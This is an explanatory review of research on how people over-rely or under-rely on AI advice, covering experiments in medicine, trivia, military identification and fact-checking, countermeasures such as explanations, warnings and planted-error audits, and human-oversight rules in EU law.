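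These two mistakes can have opposite effects. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's will be too confident when they agree, while one who gives the AI's information too little weight will change her mind too seldom when they disagree. Suppose the odds of a disease start out even, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each raise them to 4 to 1 on their own. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If both rest entirely on the same shadow in the X-ray, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

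### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency to reject an algorithm that forecasts better than people do. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

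Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. Lay people estimated a quantity from an image and forecast the popularity of songs and whether people would be attracted to each other. They followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

The two results are compatible. In the first, people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it than those who had not seen it perform. The second concerns whose advice people prefer, and someone may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but prefer her own opinion to both. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which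 made them less accurate.

Algorithm appreciation is also different from over-reliance. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's may still give it too little weight if the algorithm is far more accurate than she is.

Neither over-trust nor under-trust is fixed. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

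### Experience with AI in nine countries

People may defer to AI more once they know a little about it, then less as they learn a lot more. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture, often partly hidden, belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

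Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI. That chance rose to 25% further up the index, then fell to 16% at the top. Three-quarters of the participants were in the bottom third of the index, so the estimate for the top applies to very few people.

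The curve measures how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, so it was right only about half the time. Participants did hardly better, averaging 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds. A fall from 25% to 16% therefore doesn't by itself show better judgement. There is stronger evidence from people who had done badly in practice. When they changed an answer because of the AI's advice, the new answer was better only about half the time among those who knew least about AI, but nearly 70% of the time among those who knew most.

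*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets adopted it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. West Point teaches cadets about AI, which may have helped, but the two groups also differed in other ways, and the cadets took part three years later.

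Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected right advice. The 702 members of the public would have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 1,592.

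### Why the same people make both mistakes

In Gor and colleagues' study, teams of expert quiz players missed a chance for help from AI in 3.9% of the 998 cases where their first answer was wrong, and abandoned their first answer in 1.7% of the 666 cases where it was right. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the bigger problem, but the two rates have different denominators. Each team also saw answers from two AI systems, and in most of the 666 cases at least one system agreed with the team, so the team had little reason to change its answer.

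| | No AI agreed with the team's first answer | An AI agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Team was wrong and missed the right answer | 2.0% of 967 | 64.5% of 31 |
| Team was right and switched to a wrong answer | 12.9% of 62 | 0.5% of 604 |

When neither AI agreed with them, the players were more likely to abandon a right answer than to miss help with a wrong one. The 12.9% figure is imprecise because it represents only eight mistakes. The two groups add up to 1,664 cases, but the study reports 1,440 decisions, and Gor and colleagues do not explain the difference.

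In another part of the game, the players chose whether to let an AI answer before they knew what it would say, so they could silence one that was losing them points. Silencing the AI raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but in hindsight 73% of the decisions to silence it came too late and 18% too early. The same experts therefore often trusted an AI for too long and sometimes gave up on it too soon.

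Teams' confidence in their own answers helps explain the difference. Teams that had no answer, or were unsure of it, adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Teams that were wrong but confident missed 16.9% of their chances for help, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

This may be why experiments in which people answer first often find under-reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review test, people who had committed to a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one only 30% of the time. Kenyan clinical officers, who wrote their notes before the software checked them, also tended to underuse good advice. In the film trivia experiments, however, people could ask the AI before settling on an answer, and they accepted many wrong answers. These studies also differ in other ways, including how often the AI was wrong, so the comparison is only suggestive.

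People can also react to a system's errors only if they see them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched the algorithm fail, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a fact may never learn that the answer was wrong. Seeing errors can lead to better judgement as well as to aversion. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, who had other evidence, often overrode risk scores that were too low.

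High stakes make people more cautious about algorithms, according to research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, but cautious people can still misjudge which answers are wrong. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after accepting its system's wrong identification. Both crews believed they were under attack and had little time, but the *Vincennes* crew trusted its system too little and the Patriot crew trusted its system too much.

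### Whether better models will solve the problem

Better systems make fewer errors for people to accept, so they should reduce the harm from over-reliance. They also make human review harder to justify. For example, a user might review 1,000 answers from each of two systems and reject 5% of the right answers from both, but catch half of the weaker system's errors and only a fifth of the stronger one's.

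| | System right 80% of the time | System right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects | 100 | 2 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 100 | 8 |
| Right answers she rejects | 40 | 50 |
| Final errors with her review | 140 | 58 |
| Final errors if she accepts everything | 200 | 10 |

The better system reduces her final errors by more than half, even though she is much worse at catching its mistakes. Most of her remaining errors come from rejecting correct answers. Her review was useful with the first system, but she would make fewer errors with the better one if she accepted all its answers.

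That conclusion changes if some mistakes are much worse than others. If accepting a wrong answer does 25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her review of the better system prevents about as much harm as it causes. A hospital might therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy but prevents a few very serious errors.

The example assumes that she catches a smaller share of errors as the system improves, which is plausible for two reasons. First, people are worse at catching errors when a system is constantly accurate, according to both the flight-simulator experiments and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote. Second, the errors may change. Kahn and colleagues note that AI systems now often fail by producing plausible falsehoods, which are harder to recognise than obvious breakdowns.

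She could still miss fewer errors overall. As in the earlier calculation, that depends on whether the system's errors fall enough to make up for the smaller share she catches. It also depends on what she uses the system for, because people may respond to a better model by giving it harder or more important work.

Employers may struggle to keep reviewers alert when an AI makes few errors. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 mathematical model by Bastani and Cachon in which more reliable AI can make human vigilance harder to reward. For instance, if a company pays a bonus for each error found, a reviewer who perfectly checks all 1,000 answers from the better system in the table would earn only ten bonuses.

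## Which countermeasures work

Human review can make a good system's results worse, so a remedy that only makes people more suspicious may do harm. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its users accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that a general warning and a cue that exposes errors would each cut the share of wrong answers users accept from 70% to 50%.

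| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 70% | 78 |
| Warning that makes users reject more of everything | 70% | 50% | 66 |
| Cue that exposes errors | 90% | 50% | 82 |

The cue works better than the warning because it helps users tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It widens the gap between their acceptance rates for the two from 20 to 40 percentage points, whereas the warning leaves the gap at 20 and leads users to make 12 fewer correct decisions. The two remedies would look equally effective in a trial that measured only over-reliance.

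### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations of an AI's answers made people more likely to accept those answers, whether they were right or wrong. Many designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch errors. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

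Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help under some conditions. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because following the explanation then took much less effort than solving the maze. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected how many wrong answers people accepted. The lesson, as Welzel and Vincent (2026) summarise it in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, is that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile.

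A person can trace a route through a maze with a finger to see whether it reaches the exit. But a parent who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine usually can't test a chatbot's reasons for the dose it suggests.

### Advice in several parts

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people judge advice better when they can see its components. The 240 participants each decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. All saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, and half also saw two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. Some participants in each half also got written explanations.

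The AI's overall verdict was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Dividing by how common each kind of advice was gives the override rates:

$$\text{right advice overridden} = \frac{20.8}{75} \approx 28\% \qquad \text{wrong advice overridden} = \frac{9.7}{25} \approx 39\%$$

Participants therefore had some ability to tell wrong advice from right, but too little for their overrides to improve accuracy. They made the correct decision in 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, they would have had to override wrong advice at three times the rate they overrode right advice to break even.

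The richer displays raised the final score without improving discrimination much.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

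From the plainest display to the richest, acceptance rose by 9.6 points for right advice and 8.4 points for wrong advice. This general rise improved the score because the AI was right three times out of four. The net gain was 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points, which is the whole improvement in the last column. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, a similar rise would have lowered the score.

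When the partial verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. Showing them made almost no difference when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation from a second source, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The display also gave them more information about how the AI had reached its answer, but nothing new about the car.

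Their reaction was reasonable, since two assessments that agree are usually better evidence than one. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its partial verdicts agreed, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. In a real system, disagreement between the partial verdicts may well predict errors, but the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to use that signal.

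### Sources and evidence

Sources give people something to check an answer against. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed this work, suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

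People in that experiment opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so a trustworthy name beside the answer may have influenced them more than the page's content. That would be a problem when the source does not support the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer, and the invented court cases that lawyers filed show how convincing a false citation can look.

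In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled eight claims true or false, and half the labels were wrong. The 208 participants could open two documents of evidence beside each claim, then either use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap |
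|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |

People discriminated fairly well in all three groups, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. However, people without an explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than those with one (55% and 57%), so explanations partly replaced the documents they were meant to summarise.

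Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence helped people assess the AI. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, whereas someone at work may have a deadline. Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

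### Expressions of doubt

Another countermeasure is to have the system say that it is unsure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), another study led by Kim, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

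A phrase like this helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the system uses it more often when it is wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling the two apart. A chatbot that began every reply with "I'm not sure, but..." would not help readers do this.

People also respond to an AI's stated confidence when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims in their experiment so that high certainty did not indicate a right answer. Participants still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

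Marking the doubtful part of an answer may work better than a general hedge. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people choose between cars with help from a language model that sometimes got details wrong. Colour-coding facts by the model's confidence helped people notice the errors and choose more accurately. But Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) found mixed results when they gave 400 people logic puzzles and numerical estimates and tested highlighting, a permanent disclaimer, and a format that hinted at the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, all three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

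### Making people think first

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing* in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the group, they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, though they probably needed the help less.

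A fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from Bo's study that adding friction can make people rely less on both without helping them tell the two apart. Forcing people to answer first can also make them defend a wrong answer once they have committed to it, as many did in the hotel-review experiment.

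Friction may help more when it directs people's attention to the argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. For writing, where there is often no single right answer, Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make writers more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tried it, and writers who know what they borrowed may still miss errors in it.

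### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is a notice that AI can make mistakes, which most chatbots already display. In a 2026 randomized trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, medical students using ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses took its advice about as often whether or not they saw the standard warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific falsehoods in the AI's output.

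Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) got better results in two of three experiments. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 samples but always got one type wrong. In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it was only that AI can be biased and make errors.

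| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than the others and did about as well when the recommendations were correct, so they were better at telling the two apart. But the task was so easy that people without AI made hardly any errors, and warned participants could spot a wrong recommendation just by looking at the picture. Most users of a medical chatbot can't check its replies that easily, and a warning doesn't identify which replies to doubt.

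The third experiment repeated the second and found no significant effect while people had the AI's help. Even when warned, they made about eight times as many errors as people working alone.

After Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in their third experiment, unwarned participants still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for people who had never had its help. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

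Specific information about an AI's failures works better than a general warning. In a 2023 study by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues, 225 people judged reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds with help from an AI. Some read short descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. Unlike a general warning, the descriptions both helped people spot the AI's failures and made them rely on it more where it was accurate. Such descriptions work only if someone has identified the pattern of errors, and they may become outdated when the developer releases a new model.

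Training courses that only tell people about AI errors are less reliable, since wrong advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Letting trainees experience errors seems more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automatic diagnostic aid. Half saw the aid fail during training, and the others only heard that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although not completely. With so few participants, the study gives only a rough idea of how large the benefit is.

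### Systems that abstain or pass cases on

A system can also screen out some of its own errors by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but it declines the 20 it is least sure of, 12 of which it would have got wrong. A user who accepts all 80 remaining answers gets 8 errors instead of 20, even if her judgement is no better, and she knows which 20 questions need another source.

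In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, those whose AI sometimes withheld advice accepted more of the advice they received than those whose AI always gave it. Among participants who did not consider themselves knowledgeable, those whose AI sometimes withheld advice tended to accept less.

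The self-described experts seemed to find selective advice less tiring than constant advice. When the AI always gave advice, they accepted less of it as the session went on, although it remained sound. The selective AI reduced this decline. People who felt less competent had to make a hard decision alone each time the selective AI gave no advice.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would give no advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether selective advice makes people better at rejecting errors. Selective advice might make them worse at this if they assume that a system that sometimes withholds advice must be right whenever it gives it.

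Organisations can send uncertain cases to people instead of leaving them unanswered. Sweden's breast-screening trial did something similar, reserving the second radiologist for high-risk scans, and had good results. This works only as well as the system's estimate of which cases are difficult.

### Testing and auditing by organisations

An employer can catch errors in more ways than an individual user can. It can start by testing a system on the task it intends to hand over, using cases from its own records. The test needs many cases to rule out rare errors. If a clinic tests a tool on 100 cases and finds no harmful advice, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a tool with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the clinic would need about 300 cases with no harmful advice.

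Such tests also reveal the weaknesses people need to know about. Cabrera's results suggest that a note such as "often misses interactions with blood thinners" would help staff more than an average accuracy score. Ford's BlueCruise manual had no such note about stopped vehicles.

After adopting an AI system, an employer has to find out whether reviewers catch its errors. Airport security services test screeners with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. A hospital or benefits office could likewise plant wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue and remove them before they affected anyone. The employer could also record how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations, to measure how well she tells correct recommendations from wrong ones as well as how often she over-relies on the system.

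A few planted errors are not enough to judge one person. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, since a reviewer may easily spot an absurd dose but miss a plausible one. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers alert.

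Records of how people work can also help identify over-trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which researchers inserted plausible falsehoods into a language model's replies to 77 people. Those who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task. An employer could look for these habits before a mistake causes harm.

These countermeasures don't help a reviewer who lacks the time to check. Someone who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do only 96 a day, so the employer must either hire more reviewers or choose which cases they check.

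### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

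Other provisions require organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if this check is disproportionate under national or EU law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

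Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or specify how to ensure it. The experiments with warnings also give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it.

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the policies create a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt faulty systems they might otherwise have rejected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for nominal reviewers who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

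A nominal reviewer can also help an organisation avoid stricter rules. EU data-protection law gives people rights against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person who approves everything might seem to exempt a decision. The EU's highest court limited this workaround in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

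Human review has worked in some places where reviewers had independent evidence and enough authority to act on it. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often overrode risk scores that were too low, and Swedish radiologists working with AI found more cancers. These examples don't show that human review works without those conditions.

Defenders of human review can also point out that removing the reviewer may be worse. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about twice as often when no staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Someone wrongly accused of fraud also needs a person who will listen to their explanation and can change the decision, a benefit that error rates do not measure.

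Green proposes that agencies be required to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and that the public have a say in whether they use it at all. Tests with planted errors could supply some of that evidence, since an inspector could use them to measure whether a reviewer's role is only nominal.

Liability affects who has a reason to pay for such tests. Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts and tribunals have held organisations and professionals responsible for checking AI output, and that a disclaimer offers them limited protection. An employer loses little by giving a reviewer 72 seconds per case if only the reviewer is liable for errors, but if the employer has to pay for those errors, more time or a better system may cost less.

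A revised EU directive also holds makers liable for defects. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Liability can also push people towards rejecting good advice. If a patient can easily sue a doctor for following a wrong AI recommendation but has little chance when the doctor ignores a correct one, the doctor is safest rejecting more recommendations, including correct ones. Over-reliance would then fall, but some patients would receive worse care.
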